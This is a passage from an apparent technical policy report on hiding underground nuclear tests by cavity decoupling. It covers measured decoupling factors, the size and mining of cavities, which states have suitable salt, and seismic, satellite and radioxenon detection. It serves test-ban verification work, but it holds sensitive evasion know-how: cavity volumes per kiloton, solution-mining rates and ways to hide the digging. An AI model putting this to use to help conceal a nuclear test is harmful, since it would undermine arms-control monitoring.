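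Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, calculated how far Sterling fell short of full decoupling. He gives the cavity's volume as 19,400 cubic metres, the same as that of a sphere with a radius of 16.7 metres. Under RAND's half-overburden rule, the cavity could fully decouple up to 0.21 kilotons, so Sterling's yield was 1.8 times the limit. The gas pressure in the cavity reached about nine-tenths of the overburden pressure, which exceeded the rule's limit of half but was too low to force open cracks in the salt.

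An earlier, much larger explosion had also shocked the wall of Sterling's cavity. A cavity in undamaged salt might muffle an explosion better, but the Sterling results cannot show by how much.

### The Soviet test at Azgir

The Soviet Union ran a much larger version of the experiment at Azgir, north of the Caspian Sea in what is now Kazakhstan. On 22 December 1971 a coupled nuclear explosion created a cavity in a salt dome, and on 29 March 1976 a second device exploded inside it, 987 metres down. The cavity was dry, and a laser survey before the second shot measured its radius as 38 metres horizontally and 33 metres vertically. Murphy and Barker give the second yield as 8 kilotons, about 21 times Sterling's.

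Those dimensions imply a volume of about 200,000 cubic metres. Under the rule Sykes applied to Sterling, a cavity of that size and depth could fully decouple about 2.5 kilotons. The device's yield was therefore about three times the limit for full decoupling, and the gas pressure would have been roughly one and a half times the overburden pressure.

Adushkin and colleagues compared the amplitudes recorded at 17 portable stations, between 1 and 154 kilometres away, with those of coupled explosions in the same salt dome. They found that beyond about 70 kilometres the test had the amplitudes of a coupled explosion of about 0.27 kilotons. Dividing the test's yield of 8 kilotons by 0.27 gives their decoupling factor of about 30.

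The 30-fold drop is in apparent yield, so it can't be compared directly with Sterling's 70, which is a ratio of amplitudes. The Russian group used a relation for distant stations in which ground displacement grows with the 0.8 power of yield, so a 30-fold drop in apparent yield corresponds to a 15-fold drop in amplitude. At a fixed depth and low frequency, amplitude is closer to proportional to yield, and the drop in amplitude would be closer to 30-fold. The factor comparable with Sterling's is therefore probably between 15 and 30.

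On that estimate, overloading the cavity threefold eliminated at least half of the benefit achieved in Sterling. This counts against Latter's suggestion that a tester could fire 20 kilotons in a cavity meant for 1 or 2. Overfilling had reduced the benefit less in Cowboy's shallow cavities than it did in the deep one at Azgir, although the earlier explosion may also have weakened the Azgir cavity's wall.

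The records are also relevant to high-frequency monitoring. Within 18 kilometres, the decoupled explosion had a corner frequency of 15 to 20 hertz, while the 1971 explosion was strongest at about 2 hertz, much as theory predicts. Beyond 35 kilometres, the ground had absorbed so much high-frequency energy that the two spectra looked alike. Adushkin and colleagues nevertheless estimated that stations could detect a fully decoupled 1-kiloton explosion at 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres using frequencies of 3 to 5 hertz, and at 2,500 kilometres using 10 to 15 hertz. The longer range is hard to reconcile with the absorption they measured. They also extrapolated both ranges from a larger explosion that was only partly decoupled.

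### Stations outside the Soviet Union recorded the test

Seismic stations outside the USSR detected the 1976 test, contrary to Kitov's 2026 claim that the cavity had hidden it from them. His own 1992 paper with Adushkin and Sultanov lists readings from nine stations between 785 and 4,310 kilometres away, including one at Hagfors in Sweden. The International Seismological Centre, which compiles a worldwide bulletin from stations' reports, also located the event, using eight stations in Romania, Finland, Sweden and Norway.

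Magnitudes from four of the nine stations ranged from 3.99 to 4.75 and averaged mb 4.35. The average may be somewhat high, because the standard hard-rock formula gives mb 4.0 for a coupled explosion of 0.27 kilotons, the apparent yield that Adushkin and colleagues preferred. A reasonable range is therefore 4.0 to 4.4, compared with about 5.1 for a coupled 8-kiloton explosion.

Seismologists detected the test but mistook it for an earthquake. The published location was about 350 kilometres too far northwest, and the origin time was 29 seconds late. All eight stations lay to the west or northwest of Azgir, which made it difficult to locate the test accurately.

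A repeat would be harder to hide today, because even mb 4.0 is well above the National Research Council's detection threshold of 3.4 for Asia. Sterling's factor of 70 would reduce the signal from an 8-kiloton explosion to about mb 3.3, just below the threshold, but full decoupling at that depth would require a cavity with about three times the volume, more than 100 metres across.

The cavity must also contain gas instead of water, because water compresses far less and passes the shock on to the wall. Between 1975 and 1979 the Soviet Union fired six devices, of 0.01 to 0.5 kilotons, in another Azgir cavity that had filled with water. *Analyses of the Seismic Characteristics of U.S. and Russian Cavity Decoupled Explosions*, by Murphy, Kitov and colleagues, reports no decoupling in these tests. At 0.35 kilotons, the low-frequency signal was stronger than a coupled explosion would have produced.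 At 0.01 kilotons, the shock echoed through the water and amplified the signal near 10 hertz at least fivefold.

In *Estimation of partial decoupling of cavity events*, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories also looked for partial decoupling in two American nuclear tests, Misty Echo and Mineral Quarry. After scaling Mineral Quarry's signal to Misty Echo's yield, they found no decoupling, and coupling was instead stronger by a factor of 2.

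### Chemical explosions in hard rock

Many countries lack suitable salt, so a tester may have to use harder rock. The best data on hard rock come from a uranium mine in Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan), where Soviet scientists fired 22 chemical explosions in the summer of 1960, 10 of them coupled and 12 in cavities. The charges were 0.1, 1 or 6 tonnes, fired 290 metres down in hard limestone. The cavities were three spheres, with radii of 1.81, 2.88 and 4.92 metres, and two long chambers, each about 25 cubic metres in volume, roughly the same as the smallest sphere.

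The results agree well with the elastic theory. Charges of 0.1 tonnes produced about the same peak displacement in all three spheres, though the largest had 20 times the volume of the smallest. In the largest sphere, displacement rose in proportion to the charge from 0.1 to 6 tonnes. Murphy and colleagues concluded that all the shots at the centres of the spheres were essentially fully decoupled.

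The size of the reduction is less certain. Comparing peak displacements gives a factor of about 10 for a 1-tonne charge, but this understates the low-frequency effect because the two peaks occur at different frequencies. Murphy and colleagues compared the explosions frequency by frequency and found that the factor reached about 25, near 75 hertz. That frequency is still low for explosions this small, which have very high corner frequencies. The estimate of 25 depends on a single usable recording of the cavity shot. Their earlier estimate was 50, before they corrected a calibration error.

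The use of chemical explosives may explain part of the shortfall from 70. In computer simulations, Murphy and colleagues reproduced the factor of 25 fairly well and predicted about 60 for a nuclear explosion of the same yield in the same cavity. The prediction relies partly on data from limestone elsewhere, because they had only the density and P-wave speed of the Kirghizia rock. The results in salt also don't show such a difference, since the same group's factor of 70 for Cowboy's chemical charges equals the factor for Sterling's nuclear explosion. However, Sterling was overloaded and the best Cowboy shots were not, which could hide a real difference between the two kinds of explosive.

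American tests in a limestone mine near Magdalena, New Mexico, do little to narrow the range. Charges of 0.1 to 4 tonnes went off in chambers measuring 2 by 4 by 8.5 metres. In shots with about as much explosive per cubic metre of chamber as the 1-tonne Kirghizia test, the decoupling factors ranged from about 10 to 70. The chambers were open to the mine's main tunnel, so some of the pressure escaped, which makes the low-frequency results doubtful.

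Overfilling a cavity may reduce decoupling less in granite than in deep salt. In chemical explosions of 2.5 to 10 tonnes in granite chambers about 100 metres down, the decoupling factor stayed fairly constant until the charge was about ten times the maximum for full decoupling, then fell rapidly. However, these chambers were shallow and small, like Cowboy's.

Tunnels are much easier to dig than spheres, so the results from two long chambers in Kirghizia matter for judging evasion scenarios. The chambers measured about 6 by 2 by 2 metres and 12 by 2 by 1 metres. Kitov writes that a cavity must be spherical for the greatest reduction, and gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for tunnel-like chambers. But Murphy and colleagues, including Kitov, found that 0.1-tonne charges in the long chambers produced about the same peak displacements as in a sphere of equal volume. Kitov's range is close to the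 factor of 10 calculated from peak displacements for a sphere, so it may reflect the method of measurement more than the shape of the chamber.

These tests do not show what would happen in a heavily loaded tunnel. The long chambers held about 4 kilograms of explosive per cubic metre, a third as much as the most heavily loaded sphere, which still behaved as fully decoupled. Decoupling can also be weaker when the charge is close to the wall. A 1-tonne charge placed 1 metre from the wall of the largest sphere had a decoupling factor of only about 10, compared with 25 for the same charge at the centre of a smaller sphere. In a narrow tunnel, a large device would always be close to some part of the wall.

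### Physics Experiment 1

The United States is now repeating the comparison with larger chemical charges and far more instruments. *A multi-Physics Experiment for Low-Yield Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Myers, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) describes Physics Experiment 1 (PE1), a series in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. It includes three explosions, each using 13,580 kilograms of a mixture of RDX and TNT. Each charge has the energy of 16.3 tonnes of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024).

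For the first shot, PE1-A, on 18 October 2023, the team packed dry sand around the explosive to couple it to the rock. Stations at least 300 kilometres away recorded the signal. The team planned to fire PE1-B in 2026 in a hemispherical chamber with an 11-metre radius, large enough for full decoupling. PE1-DL would follow in 2027, with the same charge in a hemisphere with a 3.8-metre radius. The smaller chamber has about a twentieth of the volume, so it should only partly decouple the explosion.

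The main strength of the design is that the charges are identical, so analysts can compare the coupled and decoupled signals directly, without scaling one yield to another as they had to for Sterling and Azgir. The team has also kept the instruments as similar as possible between shots. But the rock is tuff, so the results will be of little use for predicting decoupling in granite or limestone.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency in charge of the programme, set off another chemical explosion in P Tunnel on 30 September 2026. NNSA (2026) described it as especially focused on detecting decoupled explosions, and linked it to the American accusation that China had conducted a decoupled test in June 2020. NNSA did not name the shot, but it was almost certainly PE1-B. That was the only large-chamber explosion planned for 2026, and *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025)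 still listed the two remaining shots for 2026 and 2027. However, NNSA could have changed the order and fired PE1-DL first.

NNSA has not announced a decoupling factor or the size of the charge or chamber. The project releases its data two years after each experiment, so data from the September shot are due in autumn 2028. Data from PE1-A, the coupled explosion used for comparison, were due in October 2025. *Seismic DAS Observations of a large underground chemical explosion in dry tuff* (Chojnicki, St. Clair and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings of PE1-A's seismic waves made with fibre-optic cable. Outside analysts cannot work out a decoupling factor for tuff until the records from the decoupled shot are public.

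### What remains untested

Nobody has published a decoupling factor for a fully decoupled nuclear explosion of several kilotons. The Azgir test had a yield that large, but its cavity was too small to decouple it fully. Sterling had a smaller yield, which was still too large for its cavity. The largest shot with published results that behaved as fully decoupled was a 6-tonne charge in limestone. PE1-B would raise this to about 16 tonnes if it worked as designed. Even then, predicting the decoupling factor at 5 kilotons would require extrapolating about 300-fold in yield.

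The theory gives some grounds for doing so, because the gas pressure stays the same if the cavity's volume increases in proportion to the yield. A 300-fold increase in volume makes the cavity only about seven times wider. But the natural cracks in the rock don't scale with the cavity. A room 10 metres across might fit between the larger fractures, whereas one 70 metres across would probably cut through many of them, and gas could then leak into them.

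This uncertainty is greatest in hard rock. The published decoupling factors for limestone come from chemical charges of a few tonnes at most, and the factor of 60 for a nuclear explosion comes from a simulation. A state planning a secret test of several kilotons in granite or limestone would have to rely on the same extrapolation as the people trying to detect it, unless it had done its own unpublished experiments.

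The factors below are ratios of low-frequency amplitude unless the table states otherwise.

| Experiment and date | Medium | Yield | Cavity | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowboy, 1959–60 | Salt | 9–907 kg, chemical | Spheres 3.7 and 9.1 m across | 70–120 with an elastic wall; about 30 and 15 when overfilled |
| Kirghizia, 1960 | Limestone | 0.1–6 tonnes, chemical | Spheres of radius 1.81–4.92 m; two long chambers of about 25 m³ | About 25 at the centre of a sphere; about 10 near the wall; long chambers similar to a sphere in peak displacement |
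| Sterling, December 1966 | Salt | 0.38 kilotons, nuclear | 19,400 m³, mean radius 16.7 m | About 70, not fully decoupled |
| Azgir, 29 March 1976 | Salt | About 8 kilotons, nuclear | Radii of 38 and 33 m | About 30 as a ratio of yields; probably 15–30 in amplitude |
| Azgir, 1975–79 | Salt | 0.01–0.5 kilotons, nuclear | Water-filled, radius about 29 m | No decoupling |
| Magdalena, results reported 1995 | Limestone | 0.1–4 tonnes, chemical | Unsealed chambers, 2 × 4 × 8.5 m | About 10–70 |
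| PE1, 30 September 2026 (almost certainly PE1-B) | Tuff | 16.3 tonnes planned, chemical | Hemisphere of radius 11 m planned | Not published |

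## Digging the cavity and what the digging gives away

Making the cavity is a mining project that takes months or years, so monitors have something to look for long before the test.

### How much rock has to come out

The usual estimate is that fully decoupling a 1-kiloton explosion in salt takes a spherical cavity with a radius of 25 metres. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, derived this figure in 1988 from the Sterling cavity, which was 828 metres down. The figure is reasonable, since scaling up Sterling's cavity gives 23 metres and RAND's half-overburden rule gives 28.

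The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to yield, so a 5-kiloton test needs five times the volume of a 1-kiloton test, though the radius rises only to 43 metres. Deeper rock can contain gas at higher pressure, so a 1-kiloton cavity at 400 metres would need about twice the volume of one at 828 metres.

Experts disagree about how large a cavity in granite needs to be. OTA suggested a radius of 20 metres for 1 kiloton because granite is stronger than salt, but acknowledged that joints and fractures might cancel the advantage. *Geologic and Engineering Constraints on the Feasibility of Clandestine Nuclear Testing*, a US Geological Survey study (Leith, 2001), also used 20 metres. The National Research Council, citing later work by Murphy, preferred 25 metres, and a cautious tester would plan for that even though it nearly doubles the volume.

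The masses below assume 2.2 tonnes per cubic metre for salt and 2.7 for granite, and each truck carries 20 tonnes.

| Cavity | Radius | Volume | Mass removed | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton, salt | 25 m | 65,500 m³ | 144,000 tonnes | 7,200 |
| 5 kilotons, salt | 43 m | 333,000 m³ | 733,000 tonnes | 36,600 |
| 1 kiloton, granite, OTA radius | 20 m | 33,500 m³ | 90,000 tonnes | 4,500 |
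| 5 kilotons, granite, OTA radius | 34 m | 164,500 m³ | 444,000 tonnes | 22,000 |
| 1 kiloton, granite, same radius as salt | 25 m | 65,500 m³ | 177,000 tonnes | 8,800 |
| 5 kilotons, granite, same radius as salt | 43 m | 333,000 m³ | 899,000 tonnes | 45,000 |

Broken rock takes up roughly 50% more space than solid rock. The spoil from the larger 1-kiloton granite cavity would make a heap 5 metres high covering 2 hectares, and the spoil from the 5-kiloton cavity would cover 10 hectares at the same height. Digging access tunnels would add to both heaps. The truckload figures for salt apply only if miners dig it out dry, and there is a much easier way to make a cavity in salt.

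### Dissolving a cavity in salt

In solution mining, workers drill a well into the salt, pump water down one pipe and draw brine up another. They control the cavity's shape by using a layer of light oil to shield part of the salt from the water. Leith gives a rule of thumb of 7 cubic metres of fresh water for each cubic metre of salt, and *Underground hydrogen storage* (2024) gives 7 to 8. At the lower figure, a cavity for a 1-kiloton test needs about 460,000 cubic metres of water. A cavity for a 5-kiloton test needs 2.3 million, enough to fill more than 900 Olympic swimming pools.

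Most of that water comes back up as brine, which the operator has to pump into the sea, a deep aquifer or the cracked rock above the salt. The operator also has to remove the brine that fills the finished cavity, because an explosion in brine is not decoupled.

Construction times vary. At Huntorf in Germany, engineers leached two caverns of 150,000 cubic metres each in 14 months, then took five months to empty each one. Leith reports that American operators commonly leach 320,000 to 400,000 cubic metres a year, enough to produce a 5-kiloton cavity in about a year. Leaching impure salt takes longer. At Jintan in eastern China, where the salt is about 79 percent pure and contains bands of mudstone and gypsum, a cavern of 187,000 cubic metres took from 2003 to 2010, according to *Mathematical model of salt cavern leaching for gas storage* (2018).

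The cost of digging would not stop anyone. Leith put the cost of leaching a cavity in salt at $1.80 per cubic metre, or $118,000 for a 1-kiloton test, and the cost of excavating hard rock at more than ten times as much. The gap is overstated, because the $1.80 leaves out the land, wells and pipelines. The American oil store from which that figure comes cost $21.80 per cubic metre in total, and at that rate a 1-kiloton cavity would cost about $1.4 million. The estimate for a 1-kiloton sphere in granite, at the smaller radius and without access tunnels, was $2.4 million in 1994.

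Keeping the empty cavity open is a more serious problem, because salt flows under pressure. The Eminence cavern in the United States, 1,700 to 2,000 metres down, lost 40 percent of its volume in two years. OTA put the depth limit for a stable empty cavity at about 1 kilometre. Shallower caverns have mostly held up. One at Bryan Mound in Texas, with a roof 366 metres across, lost only about 4 percent of its volume in some 30 years after its owners abandoned it empty. But at Kiel in Germany, part of a cavern's roof fell in when operators pumped it out. The National Research Council notes that operators have rarely emptied very large brine-filled caverns and that engineers know little about the strength of the salt left in the walls after leaching.

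### Excavating hard rock

No one has reported mining a sphere 50 metres across deep in granite, but OTA thought that cavities up to that size were probably feasible with existing technology. For anything larger, builders would have to strengthen the surrounding rock with long steel cables, which would require another network of tunnels and shafts.

Leith avoided the problem by using a long, narrow room instead of a sphere. An underground room's stability depends mostly on its span, the width of roof that stands without pillars, so a long, narrow room can hold a large volume safely. He assumed that a room up to eight times as long as it is wide would decouple as well as a sphere of equal volume. With the smaller granite volume, a room of those maximum proportions needs a span of 27 metres for 5 kilotons and 35 metres for 10 kilotons.

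Leith's record of existing caverns shows that such spans can be built. In Norway, an ice-hockey hall at Gjøvik has a span of 61 metres, and a chamber in the Joma copper mine reaches 70. Dozens of underground power stations have spans of 23 to 35 metres. Leith therefore judged a cavity for a 1-kiloton test in hard rock to be common engineering, 5 kilotons feasible, 10 kilotons feasible but rare, and 20 kilotons not feasible. The National Research Council assumes a larger radius for a given yield, which halves the yield in each of these judgements, so 5 kilotons becomes feasible but rare.

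The comparison also makes the tester's job look easier than it is. Leith calculated the necessary volumes for a depth of 828 metres, but most of the large caverns on his list are much shallower. The machine hall at Churchill Falls in Canada, for example, has a volume of 348,000 cubic metres, which would be enough for 10 kilotons at 828 metres. At its actual depth of 294 metres, by Leith's rule for depth, it would fully decouple only about 3.7 kilotons, or 1.9 with the larger radius. The Gjøvik hall is only 25 to 50 metres down, too shallow to hold in the radioactive gas from anything but a tiny explosion.

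Going deeper slows the work. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, a physics laboratory in Ontario, occupies a chamber 22 metres across and ten storeys high, more than 2 kilometres underground. The chamber's volume is roughly 12,000 cubic metres, between a fifth and a third of the cavity needed for a 1-kiloton test. Excavating it took 30 months, even though a working nickel mine already had a shaft there and the builders had chosen uniform rock under low stress. A tester would not need to dig so deep, but might have to work in worse rock.

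Long rooms are also likely to cut through more cracks that could let gas escape, because they have more wall area. A room eight times as long as it is wide and high has about 1.8 times the wall area of a sphere of equal volume. Unlike salt, hard rock does not seal its cracks afterwards.

### Where the salt is

Salt is the easier material, but many states that might want to cheat have little of it or have it in the wrong place. The second column below gives Leith's 2001 classification. He warned that surveys of offshore deposits were incomplete.

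| State | Salt suitable for large cavities | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Widespread | No thick salt at Novaya Zemlya |
| China | Widespread | No thick salt at Lop Nor; little water in the north-west |
| Iran | Widespread | Little water in arid areas |
| Iraq | Widespread | Confined to a belt of foothills between Iran and Syria |
| Pakistan | Limited | No thick salt at either test site; little water |
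| India | Very limited | No thick salt at the Pokhran test site |
| Israel | Very limited | Confined to the Dead Sea region |
| Libya | Very limited | Thickness and depth unknown |
| North Korea | None known | Hard rock only |

Russia and China could find salt, but they would have to move the device, the crew and the instruments away from their established test sites. Most thick salt also lies in regions with very few earthquakes, and salt miners do not use large explosive charges, so even a small seismic event there would attract attention. Iran is an exception because some of its deposits lie in earthquake-prone areas where drilling for oil and gas is also common.

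### Cavities that already exist

Reusing an existing cavity avoids the digging. The Soviet Union's 17 explosions at Azgir alone left nine cavities in salt, at depths of 165 to 1,500 metres, according to Aristova's *Peaceful nuclear explosions at Azgir Test Site* (2025).

In 1988 OTA estimated from seismic records that some two dozen Soviet cavities could fully decouple more than 1 kiloton. The National Research Council later counted only eight that could decouple 1 kiloton or more, with a maximum of 4.2 kilotons. All eight are at Azgir in Kazakhstan or Bukhara in Uzbekistan, so Russia lost control of them when the Soviet Union broke up. The cavities on Russian territory can decouple 0.9 kilotons at most, and many will not have lasted. Fifteen explosions near Astrakhan in the 1980s made cavities about 1 kilometre down to store gas condensate, a light liquid fuel, and most or all of them closed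 within several years.

The locations are also well known. At Lira, in western Kazakhstan, six explosions in 1983–84 left cavities of about 60,000 cubic metres, almost large enough to muffle a 1-kiloton test. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that a branch of Kazakhstan's Institute of Nuclear Physics has monitored radiation there. A state could not secretly make new cavities the same way, because that takes a coupled explosion 14 to 20 times larger than the test it wants to hide.

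Commercial caverns are much larger. *Underground hydrogen storage* puts the normal volume of a salt-dome cavern at 300,000 to 750,000 cubic metres. By volume alone, that would suit a test of 5 to 11 kilotons at Sterling's depth. But these caverns are usually at least five times as tall as they are wide, and nobody has tested a nuclear device in one. Caverns that store natural gas or compressed air would be the most useful to a tester, because an operator can empty them quickly without visible signs at the surface. An air-storage cavern at McIntosh, Alabama, stood without pressure for more than six months without a roof fall.

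### What an outside observer can see

Hard-rock mining is conspicuous. Removing the rock for the larger 5-kiloton cavity in two years would take about 60 truckloads a day. Satellites can photograph the trucks, the growing heap of spoil, and the site's roads and power lines. A tester could dump the rock in an old pit or on an existing heap if there was one available.

Solution mining can also be conspicuous. The large pumps, tanks and ponds at the Bryan Mound oil store are clearly visible from the air. But a finished cavern may show only a wellhead, and an operator who draws water from one aquifer and injects brine into another leaves little trace on the surface. Solution mining is harder to hide in a desert, where a new supply of hundreds of thousands of cubic metres of water would need explaining.

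Radar satellites can measure ground movement by comparing echoes from repeated passes. *Mining-Induced Time-Series Deformation Investigation Based on SBAS-InSAR Technique* (2019) applies this method to a solution-mined salt field of 5.7 square kilometres in Hunan, China, where years of mining had badly damaged the ground. A single deep cavity would be much harder to find. The surface would sink by an average of about 1 millimetre a year above a 1-kiloton cavity and 5 millimetres above a 5-kiloton one, assuming that the cavity shrinks by 3 percent a year and that the ground sinks by the same total volume, spread over a circle with a radius equal to the cavity's depth. The first is probably too small to notice, and the second would be noticeable only under good conditions.

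The US Bureau of Mines studied solution-mined cavities that had collapsed and formed sinkholes, and found that the ground around two of them kept settling for about seven years.

Purchases and people can also give the project away. Leith suggested watching international sales of specialised equipment, such as the multi-armed drilling rigs that miners use to cut large chambers. This would work best against states that have to import such machines and the experts to run them, and would hardly work against Russia or China. Limiting the number of people who know is harder, because the project needs miners, geologists and drivers as well as weapon designers, and any of them might talk over a period of years.

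### Cases in which the signs were hidden or unclear

Pakistan's 1998 tests show that a state can conceal some of its preparations. The day after the explosions of 28 May, Pakistani television broadcast film of the site. According to EOM, an Earth-observation magazine, analysts then compared the film with satellite images, maps and seismic data to pinpoint the site and identify some of the methods Pakistan had used before the tests to defeat observation from above.

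Images of Pakistan's other site, where it tested on 30 May, show how ambiguous construction can be. A satellite photograph from March 2000 had a resolution of about one metre and showed objects that had not been there in February 1998. ISIS, in *Pakistan's May 30 1998 Nuclear Test Site*, could not tell what they were for. They might have been for drilling new shafts, preparing a test or something unrelated. (ISIS here is the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington.)

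A working mine can hide a test from the public for years. On 16 September 1979 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of about 0.3 kilotons in a Ukrainian coal mine, and *The New York Times* reported it only in 1992. The National Research Council cites the case as a test that monitors did detect, because a Norwegian seismic array had recorded it at magnitude 3.3. But seismologists published that magnitude in 1993, when they already knew the date and place. The array picked up the signal, but the recording doesn't show that anyone recognised it at the time.

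### How far ordinary work provides cover

An established test site gives a state a reason to dig. At Degelen, part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, workers dug 181 tunnels for nuclear tests between 1961 and 1989. *The Effect of Radionuclide and Chemical Contamination on Morphological and Anatomical Parameters*, a study of plants growing there, reports that the tunnels were 500 to 1,000 metres long, with an average cross-section of about 9 square metres. Each tunnel therefore produced about 4,500 to 9,000 cubic metres of rock, and the site produced an average of roughly 30,000 to 60,000 cubic metres a year.

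Digging a cavity with a 25-metre radius for a 1-kiloton test produces as much rock as one or two years of that tunnelling, so a busy test site could plausibly hide the spoil among its usual waste rock. A cavity for a 5-kiloton test produces as much as 6 to 11 years of it. In hard rock, test-site tunnelling therefore gives good cover up to about 1 kiloton and poor cover at 5. A large mine that already moves hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year could hide more, if it has sound rock at the right depth.

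Digging is much easier to disguise in salt. OTA noted that a tester would not have to conceal a site where salt was already being mined, since a legitimate cavern and an illegal one look the same from outside. Ordinary storage projects produce cavities big enough for explosions of 5 to 10 kilotons, and satellite images would not reveal which of them an operator meant to leave empty. This cover depends on having such an industry, so it isn't available to North Korea, and a new project in a dry region would be hard to explain.

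Leith suggested building a database of solution-mining sites and companies, and having states voluntarily declare their large caverns and deep mines under the treaty. A state could still misuse a declared cavern, but finding an undeclared one would itself be suspicious.

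## Radioactive gas from a concealed test

A cavity that weakens a test's seismic waves does not reduce the radioactive material the test produces. A 1-kiloton explosion decoupled in this way may shake the ground only as much as a coupled 14-tonne explosion, but it produces about 70 times as much radioactive gas. If enough of that gas reaches a monitoring station, it can show that the explosion was nuclear.

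### Which gases escape

Most of the radioactive material stays underground. The soil filters out nearly everything except the noble gases, mainly krypton and xenon, according to OTA's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*. Noble gases hardly react with anything, so they can pass through cracks that trap other elements. Monitors look for four radioactive forms of xenon. Inspectors on the ground can also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock.

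| Isotope | Half-life | Time to fall to a thousandth | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 4 days | Recognising gas that escapes almost at once |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 22 days | Comparison with other isotopes in the first weeks |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 52 days | Detection at long range |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days | 118 days | Dating gas that escapes late |
| Argon-37 | 35 days | 350 days | Soil samples during an inspection |

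The third column is approximate because radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon. The amount of xenon-133, for example, peaks about three days after the test.

The explosion's own pressure may drive some gas out within an hour. More can seep out over weeks or months as the weather changes. Falling air pressure draws gas up through cracks, and rising pressure pushes it back down. But some of the gas diffuses into pores beside the cracks and stays there, so it doesn't sink all the way back. Over many cycles, this "barometric pumping" lifts gas much faster than diffusion could.

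Heat and pressure from the explosion can bring the gas to the surface faster. *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions* (Carrigan, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment at a Nevada site where the United States had fired a nuclear device 600 metres down in 1989. The cavity had collapsed, leaving a column of rubble, called a chimney, whose top was 200 metres below the surface. In 2012 the team pumped air and a tracer gas into the chimney for ten days, raising its pressure by about 40 millibars, roughly the pressure change in a large tropical storm. The tracer reached the surface directly above in less than two days, whereas their model predicted that barometric pumping alone would take months. Heat from a real explosion would push the gas five to ten times harder.

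However, this site is unusually leaky. *Gas transport across the low-permeability containment zone of an underground nuclear explosion* treats it as an extreme case and cites simulations in which slow seepage alone from a 5-kiloton test there would be detectable more than 1,000 kilometres away. In much less permeable rock, inspectors could still find gas at the site, but a plume might be detectable only nearby.

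### From an air sample to a source region

Particle stations draw air through a filter that catches more than 85 percent of the particles that reach it. Staff change the filter daily, let it cool for 24 hours and measure its gamma rays for another 24, according to the CTBTO, so a result takes about three days. Xenon passes through the filter, so stations need separate equipment to extract it from the air. In 2013 the network was already analysing about 18,000 xenon samples a year, the CTBTO reported.

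The equipment can detect as little as 0.1 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air, according to the National Research Council. At that level, one atom decays in each cubic metre about every three hours. For xenon-133, this corresponds to about 65 atoms per cubic metre.

Reactors and medical-isotope plants also release radioactive xenon, so detecting it does not prove that anyone has tested a weapon. Analysts therefore compare the amounts of its different isotopes. A reactor runs for months, so its longer-lived isotopes accumulate, whereas an explosion makes everything at once, so a larger share is short-lived at first. If a sample contains all four xenon isotopes, analysts can plot the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 against that of xenon-133m to xenon-131m. Explosions and reactors fall in different parts of the plot, so analysts can distinguish them without knowing when the explosion took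 place. But the method works only for the first few days, before the xenon-135 has decayed.

Medical-isotope plants are harder to rule out because they irradiate uranium only briefly, which makes their gas look more like an explosion's. The CTBTO warns that the two sources can have similar ratios, and that gas from an explosion may be no more concentrated than gas from a plant. Xenon moving underground also drifts away from the iodine that is still producing it. Carrigan and colleagues report that an analyst who ignores this effect could mistake a test for medical-isotope production during the first ten days.

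Ratios can also help to date an explosion. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so once the iodine has gone, the ratio R of xenon-131m to xenon-133 grows as

R(t) = R₀ e^((λ₁₃₃ − λ₁₃₁)t)

where t is time and each λ is a decay rate, equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. With the half-lives above, the ratio doubles about every nine and a half days.

The next step is to work out where the gas came from. Meteorologists use wind records to run a model of the atmosphere backwards from the station. For each possible place and time of release, the model gives a dilution factor d, the fraction of the released gas that would end up in each cubic metre of the sample. The measured concentration c is then

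c = M × d

where M is the amount released, after a correction for decay. Suppose that a station measures 1 millibecquerel per cubic metre and that d for some location is 10⁻¹⁶. The release there would have to be 10¹³ becquerels. A location with a dilution factor ten times larger would need to release only a tenth as much, so one reading usually fits many places. Readings from other stations, including those that detected nothing, narrow the choice.

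A seismic signal normally helps analysts locate a test. If a cavity hid that signal, they would have to trace the gas back using wind data, and the resulting region would probably be much larger than the area inspectors are allowed to search.

### How often past tests leaked

The best leakage records come from the United States and the Soviet Union. The National Research Council lists 723 American underground tests between 1961 and 1992. Of these, 105 leaked unintentionally, 287 released gas during planned operations, and 322 were counted as contained. The other nine were civil-engineering explosions or very late releases. About a quarter of the tests without planned releases leaked.

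The Soviet figure is higher, at 49 percent across two test sites. At Semipalatinsk, 161 of 340 underground tests released radioactive gas, including four explosions meant to throw earth into the air. At Novaya Zemlya, 25 of 39 did. Most of the gas came out within about a day, though some leaks lasted several days.

From these records, the council made a rough judgement that at least half of all tests near or above 1 kiloton might release enough xenon for the IMS to detect off site, even if the tester was experienced. A state trying to hide a test would take more care than one testing openly. But American officials counted a test as contained if ordinary instruments found nothing off site and no unexpected gas appeared on site within 24 hours, and modern equipment might well have detected some of those tests.

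Monitoring stations have detected xenon from some of North Korea's six declared tests but not others. A station at Yellowknife in Canada detected it two weeks after the October 2006 test, but no station found any after the May 2009 test, according to The Wire. Gas from the February 2013 test reached stations in Japan and then Russia about eight weeks later, when only about a thousandth of the xenon-133 remained. The Russian samples had a higher ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 than the Japanese ones. Carrigan and colleagues concluded that the Russian samples probably contained gas from the explosion's chimney, and that the gas detected in Japan came from a tunnel or other space nearer the surface. The ratios fit a yield of 1 to 10 kilotons, but the errors were too large to narrow that range.

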